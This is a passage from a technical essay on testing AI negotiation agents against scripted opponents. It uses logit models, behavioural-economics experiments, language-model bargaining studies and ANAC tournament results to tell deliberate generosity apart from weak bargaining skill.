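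In the most informative test, the seller stops returning the buyer's concessions partway through. Suppose the buyer again has the other shop as an outside option, worth 20 and shrinking by 10 per cent a round. The buyer opens at 40 and adds 5 a round, and the seller copies these concessions until its price reaches 85 in round five. In one version, the seller keeps copying and they agree on 70 in round seven. In the other, the seller stays at 85 and accepts nothing lower.

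A self-interested buyer should go to the other shop once it is clear that the seller has stopped conceding. Leaving in round six earns the buyer 11.8, compared with 8.9 for accepting 85 and 7.7 for raising its offer until round ten and then leaving. One or two more offers could be a sensible check, but by the end the buyer is conceding with no sign that the seller will concede in return.

An altruist might accept 85 in round six, because the seller gains three times as much as the buyer. It only has to value the seller's gain about 0.11 times as much as its own. A buyer that gives only to those who give back would leave. So if a buyer pays 85 after the seller has stopped conceding, its earlier concessions probably didn't depend on getting something in return. It may be an altruist, or it may not have noticed that the seller stopped. To check whether it noticed, an evaluator can ask it to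 state the seller's last three prices before it decides.

Leaving doesn't show why the buyer reciprocated earlier. A self-interested buyer returns concessions because doing so brings the price down, and it stops when this no longer works. A buyer that wants to reward kindness and punish meanness, and so cares more or less about the seller's gain depending on how the seller behaves, also stops. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs a situation where the buyer can't gain anything more by returning a favour, such as the last move of a deal with a seller it won't meet again.

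Programmers have mostly treated reciprocity as a tactic. Faratin and colleagues recommend copying the opponent's concessions as protection against exploitation when an agent is under little pressure to reach a deal. In their experiments with long deadlines, the copying tactics came close to the best tactic but never beat it. Lee and Chang tested six tactics in nearly 945,000 simulated negotiations over two issues. Copying absolute concessions came second to Boulware for average payoff, copying relative concessions came fourth, and copying averaged concessions came last. These payoff figures leave out failed negotiations, so they overstate how well any tactic that often causes deadlock performs.

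### Concessions on several issues

When a negotiation covers several issues, a concession can help the other side much more than it hurts the giver. Suppose the buyer could also pay in advance, which would cost it 2 and be worth 12 to the seller. If the scripted seller measures concessions by their value to itself, it gives up 12 in return, for example by cutting its price by that amount. The buyer ends up 10 better off and the seller no worse off.

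Suppose the buyer instead gives up a warranty that is worth 12 to it and would cost the seller 2 to provide. The seller returns 2, so the buyer is 10 worse off and the seller has gained nothing. Both buyers made one concession and got one back, but the second chose badly. Altruism can't explain the choice if the buyer knew how the script would respond. Even a buyer that expected nothing in return would have to value the seller's gain at least six times as highly as its own.

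Lee and Chang point out that this difference in values lets both sides look for concessions that give up little and bring large returns. The script can therefore measure how well an agent finds out what the other side wants and gets a lot in exchange for it, a skill that price haggling doesn't need.

The best-known tit-for-tat agent for such contracts is Nice Tit for Tat, which reached the finals of ANAC 2011. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, explain that an agent can return a favour in four ways, because it can measure both the concession it receives and the one it makes by its own utility or by its opponent's. They use the agent's own utility for both, because it is the only one the agent knows and estimates of the opponent's preferences are unreliable.

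Simple matching of this kind was too generous. If the agent gives up one unit of utility for every unit it receives, it will settle for half of its best result, although many ANAC contracts would give both sides much more. Nice Tit for Tat therefore uses the opponent's offers to estimate the opponent's preferences, and from these it locates the Nash point, the deal that maximises the product of both sides' gains. If the opponent's offer is 70 per cent of the way to that point, the agent's offer also goes 70 per cent of the way, from its own side. Among the contracts at its target utility, the agent looks for the one the opponent will like most.

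When price is the only issue, this is the same as copying money. In the running example, the Nash point is a price of 70, so a buyer that has moved from 40 to 61 has gone 70 per cent of the way, and the seller asks 79, as it would under the money rule. With several issues, the best reply is much harder to calculate, because every offer also changes the agent's estimate of what its opponent wants. A clever opponent might gain by disguising its preferences.

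Nice Tit for Tat was the only matcher in the 2011 tournament. Baarslag and colleagues conclude that matching kept it out of the top ranks because it didn't take enough from opponents that conceded easily. Here, the agent's even-handedness came from a rule its designers chose, and it lowered the agent's score because the contest scored agents on their own payoffs.

### Knowing what the other side wants

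Language models seem to have trouble trading one issue against another when a negotiation covers several. Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery, model and warranty. They drew each side's priorities at random, then gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of what the other side wanted. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition. The list came with advice to demand something in return for every concession and to leave the other side just enough to accept.

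In the table, a payoff of 0 is the worst permitted contract and 1 is the agent's ideal.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Informing the seller helped the buyer. The seller's own payoff fell by 0.044, but each figure has a standard error of nearly 0.02, so the drop could be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that the seller gained nothing from information it should have been able to use.

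The payoffs appear to cover only completed deals. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, informing the seller lowers its average payoff from about 0.39 to 0.31 and leaves the buyer's almost unchanged, going from 0.57 to 0.56. By that measure, the seller's loss came from failed deals and didn't benefit the buyer. But the rise in failures may not be reliable. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's payoff, by 0.070, but the failure rate barely changed.

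The models did take in the information. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70 per cent of an informed buyer's beliefs identified one of the seller's top five priorities and the direction the seller preferred. Since the seller's priorities were listed in the prompt at every turn, this mostly shows that the buyer picked up information it had been given. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is better evidence of inference.

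The problem was the one-sided concessions described earlier, and sellers made more of them than buyers did. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers that gave up their preferred model or interior got about the same price as those that didn't, differing by less than $1,000 on average.

The researchers then made both agents plan a trade before every offer, naming something to concede, something to demand and a package combining the two. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent. The average distance from the nearest Pareto-optimal contract, on the same payoff scale, rose from 0.053 to 0.058, well within the margin of error. Knowing each other's priorities had made a larger difference, reducing the distance from 0.084 to 0.053.

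One exchange shows how sensible plans can conflict. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each asked for something in return, but the seller's offer removed the higher allowance the buyer wanted, and they were no closer to a deal.

Weak bargaining skill seems a better explanation than a wish to share, because the prompts told the agents to maximise their own payoff and not to give things away for nothing. But the prompts also stressed that making a deal was important and that almost any deal was better than none, so a seller that gives way may be following those instructions.

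A seller may also make a well-chosen concession and get nothing in return because the other model rarely concedes. A scripted tit-for-tat opponent returns every concession, so an agent that still got the worse deal against it would have chosen poor concessions or failed to use the ones it received.

Two agents that trade equal concessions will produce a link between opening and final prices without any error of judgement, so the link that Cosentino and colleagues attribute to anchoring may have another explanation. Against the money copier, for example, every 10 that the buyer takes off its opening offer lowers the final price by 5.

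*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* comes close to testing a language model against tit-for-tat. The researchers wrote seven prompts for a buyer–seller game, including one that told the model to play tit-for-tat and others that told it to be fully rational or to value fairness. No prompt did best against all the others. For each pairing of prompts, two copies of Gemini-2.5-Flash also played 20 negotiations in a row and could read the earlier ones. In most pairings, the first agent earned about as much in the last five negotiations as in the first five. This suggests that the models learned little about exploiting a familiar partner. However, a model told to play tit-for-tat doesn't have to return concessions by a fixed amount, so there is no exact best reply to compare the models' play with.

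## How can deliberate sharing be told from weak skill?

A buyer that pays 70 to a seller that would have taken 55 loses 15. The buyer may be self-interested and have misjudged the seller, or it may be capable and have wanted an even split. Repeating the same negotiation would measure the average loss more precisely, but both kinds of buyer can produce the same average. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to change something that would affect one kind of buyer and not the other. Economists worked on this problem in the 1990s, when people in laboratory experiments repeatedly gave away money they could have kept, and several of their methods carry over to scripted sellers.

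### A model with both sharing and error

Suppose the buyer knows that the seller will accept either 55 or 70 and has to choose one of the two. Call the cost of paying the higher price c and the seller's extra gain g, both 15 here. The buyer puts a weight w on the seller's gain, and μ is the size of its errors. In the logit model, a standard description of imperfect choice, the probability that it pays the higher price is

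P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((c − w × g) ÷ μ))

With μ near zero, the buyer almost always picks the option it prefers. As μ grows, its choices become closer to random, but it still makes large mistakes less often than small ones.

A self-interested buyer with μ = 15 pays 70 in 27 per cent of negotiations, and so does an altruist with w = 0.5 and μ = 7.5. The altruist also prefers to pay 55, but the higher price lowers its utility less, so a smaller μ is enough to make it pay 70 as often. Data from this one situation determine only the ratio of 1 − w to μ, and infinitely many pairs of values share that ratio.

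Now suppose a sponsor pays the seller an extra 2 for every 1 the buyer pays above 55. Paying 70 instead of 55 still costs the buyer 15, but the seller gains 45.

| Cost to the buyer | Gain to the seller | Self-interested buyer pays more | Altruist pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 27% | 27% |
| 15 | 45 | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 15 | 42% | 58% |

The frequencies in the first two rows are enough to calculate the two unknowns, w and μ. The first and third rows would also be enough if the formula were exactly right, but a change in cost is harder to interpret. Both buyers give more often when giving costs less, since a self-interested buyer is also more careless when carelessness costs little. Only the altruist responds to a larger gain for the seller.

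A buyer may also have a habit of agreeing that depends on neither number. We can allow for this by adding a constant to the formula, but the evaluator then needs all three rows, because both the cost and the gain have to vary. The constant would also include what economists call warm glow, a satisfaction from giving that doesn't depend on what the recipient gets, and these payoffs can't separate that from a habit of agreeing.

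Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, ran an experiment with 32 students that separately varied how much a giver got back and how much others received. Each student decided ten times how many of 25 tokens to give up, without learning what anyone else had done. A student earned 5 cents for each token kept. For each token given up, the student got back 2 or 4 cents, and every other group member got between 2 and 12 cents.

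In pairs where the partner got 6 cents per token, students gave an average of 7.7 tokens when each token cost them 3 cents and 11.7 when it cost them 1 cent. Error could explain that difference. But when the cost stayed at 1 cent and the partner's gain per token rose from 2 to 12 cents, the average rose from 6.7 to 14.5, and a self-interested student has no reason to respond to the partner's gain. A model with one altruism weight and one error parameter reproduced the pattern across all ten decisions, and both parameters were statistically significant.

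James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) also varied how much the recipient gained for each point the giver gave up, and they tested whether people's choices were consistent with a stable preference. Suppose an agent divides 60 tokens, each worth 1 point to either side, and keeps 20 and gives 40. It then divides 40 tokens, each worth 1 point to itself and 3 to the other side, and keeps 35 and gives 5, so the other side gets 15 points. These choices are inconsistent because in each round the agent could have given both sides at least as many points as they got in the other round, with tokens left over.

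In the first division, the agent chose 20 for itself and 40 for the other side when it could have had 35 and 25, which beats its later choice of 35 and 15. In the second, it chose 35 and 15 when it could have had 20 and 60, which beats its earlier choice of 20 and 40. No stable preference that favours more for each side fits both choices. Many such contradictions would be strong evidence against deliberate sharing. Their absence is weaker evidence for it, because an agent that always gives away half its tokens out of habit never contradicts itself.

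### Kindness and confusion in public-goods games

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, had students play for ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups every round and 60 tokens each. A student earned one cent for each token they kept, and every member of the group earned half a cent for each token in the pot. Contributing a token cost the giver half a cent and gave the other four members two cents between them. The most profitable choice was to contribute nothing, so any mistake meant giving too much and would look like kindness even if the student was only confused.

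Andreoni assigned 40 students to each of three conditions. The first was the ordinary game. The second used ordinary pay but showed students how their earnings ranked within the group, because seeing a rank might change behaviour even without affecting pay. The third paid students by that rank, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but the total pay was now fixed, so students could no longer make the group richer by cooperating.

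| Condition | Share of tokens contributed | Students contributing anything |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44.1% | 72.3% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 22.8% | 56.8% |
| Pay by rank | 12.6% | 25.5% |

Andreoni attributes the decisions to contribute that remain under pay by rank to confusion, and the difference between the second and third conditions to kindness. The difference between the first and second could be due to either. Over the ten rounds, kindness accounted for an average of between 43 and 67 per cent of decisions to contribute. The share due to confusion fell from 81 per cent in the first round to 14 per cent in the last.

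Showing students their rank roughly halved contributions without changing anyone's incentives. Adding a line to an AI agent's prompt may cause a similar shift, and an evaluator can't assume that the line removed only confusion or only a motive to share.

Paying by rank has also changed how people bargain. Andreoni recalls an experiment by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth in which bargainers often turned down an offer and then proposed a split that would give them less. Judged by payoffs alone, this is an obvious blunder. When Gary Bolton later paid bargainers by rank, they made substantially fewer of these proposals, which suggests that some bargainers had been willing to give up money for a fairer split.

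*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) compared 20 students who played in groups of four people with 32 who each played with three computers. The students knew which kind of group they were in. Before each round, those playing with computers learned how much the computers would contribute and that their own choice wouldn't affect it. No other person could gain from a contribution in the computer groups, so Houser and Kurzban attributed all the students' contributions there to confusion.

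Students contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens when playing with people and 28.6 per cent when playing with computers. Dividing the second figure by the first attributes 54 per cent of all contributions to confusion. The calculation assumes that people are equally confused in both conditions, but knowing the computers' contributions in advance could make the game easier to understand, in which case the experiment understates confusion. Some students may also have disbelieved the instructions, avoided looking greedy, or tried to save the experimenters money, and the experiment counts all of these as confusion.

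In both studies, confusion and kindness each explain roughly half of the giving, but the researchers disagree about why giving declines. Andreoni thinks kind players became frustrated when others didn't reciprocate. Houser and Kurzban found that falling confusion could explain the whole decline. So if an AI agent concedes less after several negotiations with the same script, that alone doesn't show that it has learned the rule.

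### Changing one thing at a time

The closest equivalent of playing with computers is to tell the buyer that the seller is a program and that the evaluator deletes its earnings. A buyer that pays 70 for the seller's sake should then switch to 55, while a self-interested buyer that pays 70 by mistake should keep doing so.

Language models complicate this test because the seller in most simulations is already fictional. A model may doubt the statement, treat it as part of a role-play, or stay polite to a program out of habit, and its continued generosity would then look like weak skill. The statement could also make a confused model think harder about its own payoff, and the resulting improvement would look like a decision to stop sharing. To limit both problems, the evaluator can use two messages that differ only in who gets the money, and ask the model afterwards who it thought would get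 it. The evaluator can also make the money real, for example by donating the seller's earnings to a charity in one version.

With the sponsor from the earlier example, the evaluator can raise the seller's gain without changing the buyer's cost. The altruist then pays 70 more often, and the self-interested buyer doesn't change. An inequity-averse buyer that paid 70 for an even split would return to 55, because paying 70 would now leave it with 30 and the seller with 60. If it could name any price, it would offer 62.50, which gives each side 37.50.

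A buyer that mistakes the sponsor's money for its own could look like an altruist here. A control version in which the sponsor's contribution goes to nobody would expose the mistake, because an altruist would stop pursuing the bonus, while a buyer that misread it might continue.

If the evaluator tells the agent the opponent's script, ignorance of the opponent can no longer explain its offers. For example, the price-cutting seller comes down by 10 a round to 50, and a buyer might offer it 70 in round three before seeing the script. Once told the script, a buyer that only lacked information should wait until round five and offer 50, while one that wants an even split should offer 70 in round three again.

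But a buyer that knows the rule and can't work out its consequences may also repeat its old offer. The evaluator can first reveal the rule and then list what each side would gain from closing in each round. A buyer that changes its offer only after seeing the list had trouble with the calculation. A switch to 50 doesn't prove pure self-interest, because an altruist with a weight of 0.3 would also wait. It values the deal in round five at 34.8 and the even split in round three at 31.6.

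Ordering the agent to maximise its own payoff seems the most direct test, though the result can be ambiguous. A capable agent that had been sharing should stop, and an incapable one should lose about as much as before. But an agent that ignored the order and kept sharing would lose about as much too. The order may also work as a hint about how to play, much like the strategic guidance in Smithline and colleagues' prompts, so it could reduce both mistakes and gifts.

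Testing an agent with several different goals is more informative than testing it with one. Against the price-cutting seller, the buyer maximises its own gain by offering 50 in round five, gets the best even split by offering 70 in round three, and maximises the combined gain by closing in round one at a price of 90 or more. An agent that does each of these when told to pursue the matching goal has the skill to serve all three, so its behaviour with no stated goal is good evidence of its default preference. An agent that offers 70 in round three whichever goal it is given may be unable to plan or may be ignoring its instructions, so its even split is weak evidence of its preference.

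The evaluator can also ask the agent for the best reply before it plays. A wrong answer shows that the agent lacks at least part of the skill. If the agent answers correctly and still pays more, deliberate sharing becomes more likely. Andreoni ran a similar check after his last round by asking students which choice would earn the most in two made-up situations. Of the 40 students in the ordinary game, 22 had contributed in that round, and only two of those 22 answered incorrectly. So most of the late contributors seem to have known that they were giving money away, although the questions themselves may have cleared up some confusion.

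Asking before play can change how the agent plays, because the question implies that the best reply is the goal. With a language model, unlike a human subject, the evaluator can avoid this by asking one copy and having another negotiate without seeing the question.

A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the agent can act on it over ten rounds. Knowing their partners' priorities similarly did little for Cosentino and colleagues' models. To check whether the agent can act on its answer, the evaluator can tell it to carry out its own stated plan. An agent that follows the plan when told to, but concedes more when left to choose, probably prefers to concede more.

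### Predictions for four kinds of buyer

The four scripts also separate the explanations if the evaluator considers the whole pattern of results. The table below uses the earlier versions of the scripts and assumes every buyer knows the rules. The hardliner asks 95, and the buyer has an outside option of 20. The tit-for-tat seller matches concessions in money, and the buyer has to open at 40. The altruist's weight on the seller's gain is 0.3, and the inequity-averse buyer's weights on being behind and being ahead are both 0.6.

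The unskilled buyer follows the logit model with μ = 10. It chooses whether to accept or leave against the hardliner, which round to accept in against Boulware and Conceder, and which of the previous section's six step sizes to use against tit-for-tat. The number in brackets is the buyer's average loss.

| Script | Skilled, self-interested | Unskilled, self-interested | Skilled, altruistic | Skilled, inequity-averse |
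|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | Leaves at once (0) | Accepts 95 in 18% of cases (2.7) | Accepts 95 at once (15) | Leaves at once (0) |
| Boulware | Pays 40 in round ten (0) | Accepts before round ten in 60% of cases (9.7) | Pays 40 in round ten (0) | Pays 70 in round nine (10.3) |
| Conceder | Pays 57.6 in round five (0) | Accepts in any of the ten rounds (2.0) | Pays 67.1 in round three (1.2) | Pays 70 in round three (3.5) |
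| Tit-for-tat | Pays 70 in round two (0) | Concedes at varying speeds, sometimes without a deal (4.4) | Pays 70 in round two (0) | Pays 70 in round two (0) |

Against the Boulware, the unskilled buyer and the inequity-averse buyer lose almost the same amount on average. But the unskilled buyer accepts in different rounds at prices between 40 and 100, while the inequity-averse buyer pays 70 in round nine every time. A report that gives only the average loss leaves out the evidence that distinguishes them.

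The altruist and the inequity-averse buyer share with different opponents. The altruist gives nothing to the Boulware but gives 15 to the hardliner, because the hardliner gains far more than the altruist gives up. The inequity-averse buyer refuses the hardliner's lopsided deal, but gives up 10.3 with the Boulware to avoid a deal lopsided in its own favour. An evaluator who tested for generosity with only one of these scripts would miss one kind of sharing.

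All three skilled buyers act the same way against tit-for-tat, so a loss there points to weak skill, at least for preferences of these strengths. The predictions for the altruist depend more on the exact weight, and all four hold only for weights between about 0.27 and 0.31.

Real mistakes may also be less random than the logit model assumes. A buyer that always accepts in round three is as consistent as one with a firm preference, so the paired timing test compares prices as well as rounds. An agent can also be both generous and error-prone, in which case no column will match and the evaluator has to estimate the weight and the error size jointly from all the results.

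### Similar totals from different behaviour

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* shows how much a single total can hide. In the study, 216 people recruited online traded coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar, and could gain by swapping chips they valued little for chips they valued more. Each player proposed three trades per game and earned real money from one of their two games.

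The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Bayesian agents, which are programs built to estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and reject. The table covers the three-colour version. The second column shows each group's total gain relative to the most it could have achieved, and the last two describe the proposals that another player accepted.

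| Players | Share of the possible gain | Proposer's average gain | Chips given per chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals, but GPT-4o gained about a third as much from its own accepted proposals as people did from theirs. It made up the difference because the other players in its group were copies of itself and made equally generous proposals. The same generosity could have reduced its total against the Bayesian agents, but the study never mixed player types.

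It is doubtful that the models meant to share, because the prompt told them to make as much money as possible and to propose only trades that gave them a gain. In the two-colour version, Gemini 1.5 Pro still lost an average of 30 cents on its accepted proposals. It either broke the rule or misjudged what the trades were worth.

The set-up made misjudgements more likely for the models than for people. People drafting a proposal saw on screen how it would change the total value of their chips. The printed prompts include the value change when a model receives an offer, but the model has to calculate it when making one. A follow-up could show models the result of each draft proposal before they send it. If the loss-making proposals then disappeared, arithmetic errors would be their likely cause.

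The researchers suggest that training on cooperative conversations, a cautious style of play and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes may all have contributed, but they acknowledge that their data can't separate reasoning limits from social norms. Asking about motives didn't help much even with human players. Some described their strategy as collaborative and others as profit-seeking, but neither description was related to how well they did.

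The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which are newer but smaller than the two language models from 2024. About 90 per cent of the smaller models' offers swapped one chip for one chip. Because two players can value the chips very differently, a swap that looks fair may just be a simple way to fill in the form.

### Does training add skill or change the goal?

An agent may earn more after training because it bargains better or because it has learned to put more weight on its own earnings, so the increase alone doesn't show that it lacked skill before. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by the economist Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, offers evidence on both possibilities.

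The study began with a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, in which neither side knew the other's limit. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded faster than any of them. It took 77 per cent of the surplus in its deals and reached a deal in 96 per cent of the negotiations where one could benefit both sides.

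Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the buyers, got only 24 per cent of the surplus and closed the fewest deals, at 86 per cent. An agent that wanted to help its partner would have little reason to let so many useful deals fail. As a seller, the same model closed 95 per cent of deals and took 58 per cent of the surplus, close to GPT-4.1 and ahead of DeepSeek-V3. These results fit weakness in the buyer's role better than a general wish to share.

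The researchers then trained two small open models, the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning.

Against GPT-4.1, imitation training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's share of the surplus as a buyer from 22.4 to 40.8 per cent, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal from 53.5 to 69.8 per cent. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough measure of what the model earned overall, which rose from about 12 to 28 per cent of the available surplus. A change of goal alone would not easily explain why it closed more deals and on better terms, so the untrained model had probably lacked skill.

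The 14-billion-parameter model, however, became more demanding as a seller without earning more. Imitation training raised its share of the surplus in completed deals from about 39 per cent to between 51 and 68 per cent, but its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. Overall, it took at most 34 per cent of the available surplus, down from 38 per cent. The terms of its deals alone would therefore wrongly suggest that training had fixed a weakness.

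Reinforcement learning reversed most of these changes. The 14-billion-parameter seller again closed 99 per cent of negotiations and took 40 per cent of the surplus. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which gave points for well-formed and consistent moves, plus the model's share of the surplus if it made a deal. A sensible refusal and a loss-making deal both earned zero for the bargaining part, so the model had no reason to prefer the refusal.

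That explanation works better for the seller than for the smaller buyer. By closing more deals, the 14-billion seller raised its overall take to about 40 per cent, which is the kind of gain the reward was meant to produce. The 8-billion buyer's share fell to 20.4 per cent, so even if it had closed every negotiation, it would have taken less overall than the 28 per cent it took after imitation alone. A reward for surplus shouldn't push a capable learner in that direction. The points for well-formed moves may have outweighed the reward for bargaining, or the training may not have found the better strategy.

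Results against o3-mini, which neither model had trained against, also suggest that imitation taught some skill. On the cheapest fifth of goods, the untrained 8-billion-parameter buyer took 1.8 per cent of the surplus, and after imitation it took 31.5 per cent. The untrained buyer gave away a much smaller share on expensive goods, which a fixed wish to share wouldn't explain. The behaviour after imitation could still be a simple rule, such as always holding out for a third of the surplus.

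GPT-4.1 and o3-mini follow no known rule, so the researchers couldn't check whether holding out was right in a particular negotiation. With a scripted buyer they could, and the test with several instructions could then separate skill from goals. For example, an evaluator could tell the 14-billion-parameter seller, before and after imitation training, to get the best even split it can. If the seller had learned to bargain, it should follow this instruction better after training. If it had learned only to hold out, it would probably keep losing deals that an even split would have closed.

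## Do results against scripts hold against counterparts that adapt?

The price-cutting seller gains 6.6 when a buyer waits until round five and offers 50, but it would gain 50 if the buyer offered 90 in round one. The script keeps cutting its price however often a buyer does this. A person who sold to the same buyer every week would soon stop, and the buyer could no longer gain 32.8 by waiting. Tit-for-tat responds to the buyer's offers, but its rule never changes either. An agent that does as well as possible against every script may still do badly against an opponent that learns.

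### Memorised tricks and recognised tactics

An agent can beat a fixed opponent by memorizing what works against it. A buyer trained only against the Conceder could learn to accept in round five without learning anything about prices or delay, and its loss would be zero. To detect this, an evaluator can keep the price schedule and change how fast payoffs shrink. If they shrink by 3 per cent a round instead of 10, the buyer should wait until round ten, and accepting in round five loses it 8.1. If they shrink by 30 per cent, it should accept in round one, and accepting in round five loses it 8.8. A buyer that weighs the falling price against the shrinking payoffs gets all three cases right, and the evaluator can still compute every loss exactly.

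The same change helps if a language model recognises the tactic from its training data. ANAC has published its agents' code since 2010, as Aydoğan and colleagues note, and the classic scripts appear in many papers, so the training data probably includes descriptions of them. A good human negotiator would also recognise a Boulware seller, so recognition isn't cheating. It distorts the result only if the model repeats a stock reply that happens to fit the test, and unusual values for the discount or the exponent make such a reply fail.

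Recognising a script may not help an agent much. Cosentino and colleagues' models gained little from knowing the other side's priorities. Knowing its tactic is different, however, and nobody seems to have measured how much recognising a script reduces an agent's loss. An evaluator could ask a separate copy of the model to name the opponent's rule after a few rounds, then compare the agent's losses when the copy was right with its losses when the copy was wrong.

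If a model recognises that its opponent is scripted, this is a bigger problem for tests of motive. A model that realises it is facing a textbook program may also realise that nobody will receive the seller's money, and stop sharing for that reason.

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent bargaining strategies that still work against unfamiliar counterparts. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to bargain from rewards based on its economic results. After training, it took more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in their reasoning modes. It also performed well against stronger counterparts it had never faced and against hostile personas. However, the negotiations involved only two parties, and a hostile persona can behave as rigidly as a script.

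### How the field of opponents changes the ranking

An average over several scripts depends on how often each one appears. In the timing tests, one buyer raises its limit by 6 a round and loses 0.2 to the Conceder and 13.8 to the Boulware. Another waits for the last round and loses 4.6 to the Conceder and nothing to the Boulware. The first buyer has the lower average loss only if Conceders make up more than about 76 per cent of the opponents. The loss to each script stays the same whatever else is in the test, so an evaluator should report each loss separately and treat any overall ranking with caution.

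Tournaments have the same problem on a larger scale. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents*, analysed ANAC 2011, in which 18 programs competed for eight places in the final. The programs couldn't carry anything over between negotiations, but many adapted within a negotiation. Gahboninho, for example, begins by testing whether its opponent responds to small concessions. It then gives almost nothing to opponents that concede and yields to those more stubborn than itself.

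Gahboninho won the qualifying round with an average score of 0.756, against 0.708 for HardHeaded. HardHeaded won the final with 0.749, against 0.740 for Gahboninho. By then the weaker programs had been eliminated, the final used fewer scenarios, and the teams had had two weeks to revise their entries. Any of these changes could explain the reversal.

ValueModelAgent fell from third place to last, and one scenario shows how a fixed rule can fail when conditions change. The program never accepts a deal worth less than 0.7 to it before discounting. The scenario offered only three deals: an even split worth 0.3 to each side, and two lopsided ones worth 1 to one side and 0.16 to the other. ValueModelAgent could therefore accept only the deal worth 1 to it, and it averaged 0.137, while HardHeaded averaged 0.571.

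Baarslag and colleagues then tested whether a player would gain by switching to another finalist's program. They recorded each program's average score against every other program and against a copy of itself. The table gives the results for four of the eight programs. Each row shows one program's scores against the opponents listed across the top.

| Program | Against AgentK2 | Against Gahboninho | Against Nice Tit for Tat | Against HardHeaded |
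|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentK2 | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 0.556 |
| Gahboninho | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.574 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 0.683 | 0.716 | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| HardHeaded | 0.732 | 0.706 | 0.764 | 0.576 |

Among the eight finalists, Gahboninho does best against AgentK2, Nice Tit for Tat does best against Gahboninho, and AgentK2 does best against Nice Tit for Tat. If two players keep switching to whichever program does best against the other's, they end up repeating this cycle forever, no matter which pair of programs they start with.

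HardHeaded isn't part of the circle, even though it outscored its opponent in all seven of its pairings. A program can beat its opponent without getting the best result available. Against each of the three programs in the circle, some other finalist would have scored between 0.010 and 0.029 more than HardHeaded did.

HardHeaded also does badly against itself, but the tournament didn't count negotiations between two copies of the same program. Based on the published scores, Gahboninho would have won the final by 0.736 to 0.727 if those negotiations had counted.

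The researchers also considered tournaments of eight players, each using one of the top three programs. They let players switch programs one at a time until nobody could gain. All eight players ended up using Gahboninho from 92 per cent of the possible starting mixtures. Each then scored 0.713 and would have scored 0.706 by switching to HardHeaded. The other 8 per cent led to six players using HardHeaded and two using IAMhaggler2011, a softer program. A tournament in which all eight use HardHeaded isn't stable, because a player can raise its score from 0.576 to 0.611 by switching to IAMhaggler2011.

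The same study allows a rough check on whether behaviour against scripts predicts success against adaptive programs. If we rank the eight finalists by how little they conceded to Conceder Linear and compare that order with their places in the final, the rank correlation is only about 0.2, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For concessions to Hardliner, it is about 0.05. Eight programs are too few for a precise estimate, four of them had almost the same score in the final, and a concession rate doesn't measure how much a program lost. Still, nobody could have predicted the results of the final from concessions to these two scripts.

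Agents in later competitions also ranked differently when they were tested another way. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that a program called DoNA came second in ANAC 2014 but last in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), MiCRO, which makes the smallest possible concession each time its opponent makes a new offer, finished ninth of 19 in one competition but formed the best equilibrium of all the entrants in the switching test.

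MiCRO does not model its opponent or learn, but it consistently outperformed top agents from several ANAC editions. Its creators suspect that the traditional ANAC scenarios are too simple for sophisticated opponent modelling to help much. If so, an agent can do well there against adaptive opponents without adapting much itself, and its success is weak evidence that it could cope with a more complicated negotiation.

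### The GLEE competition agent

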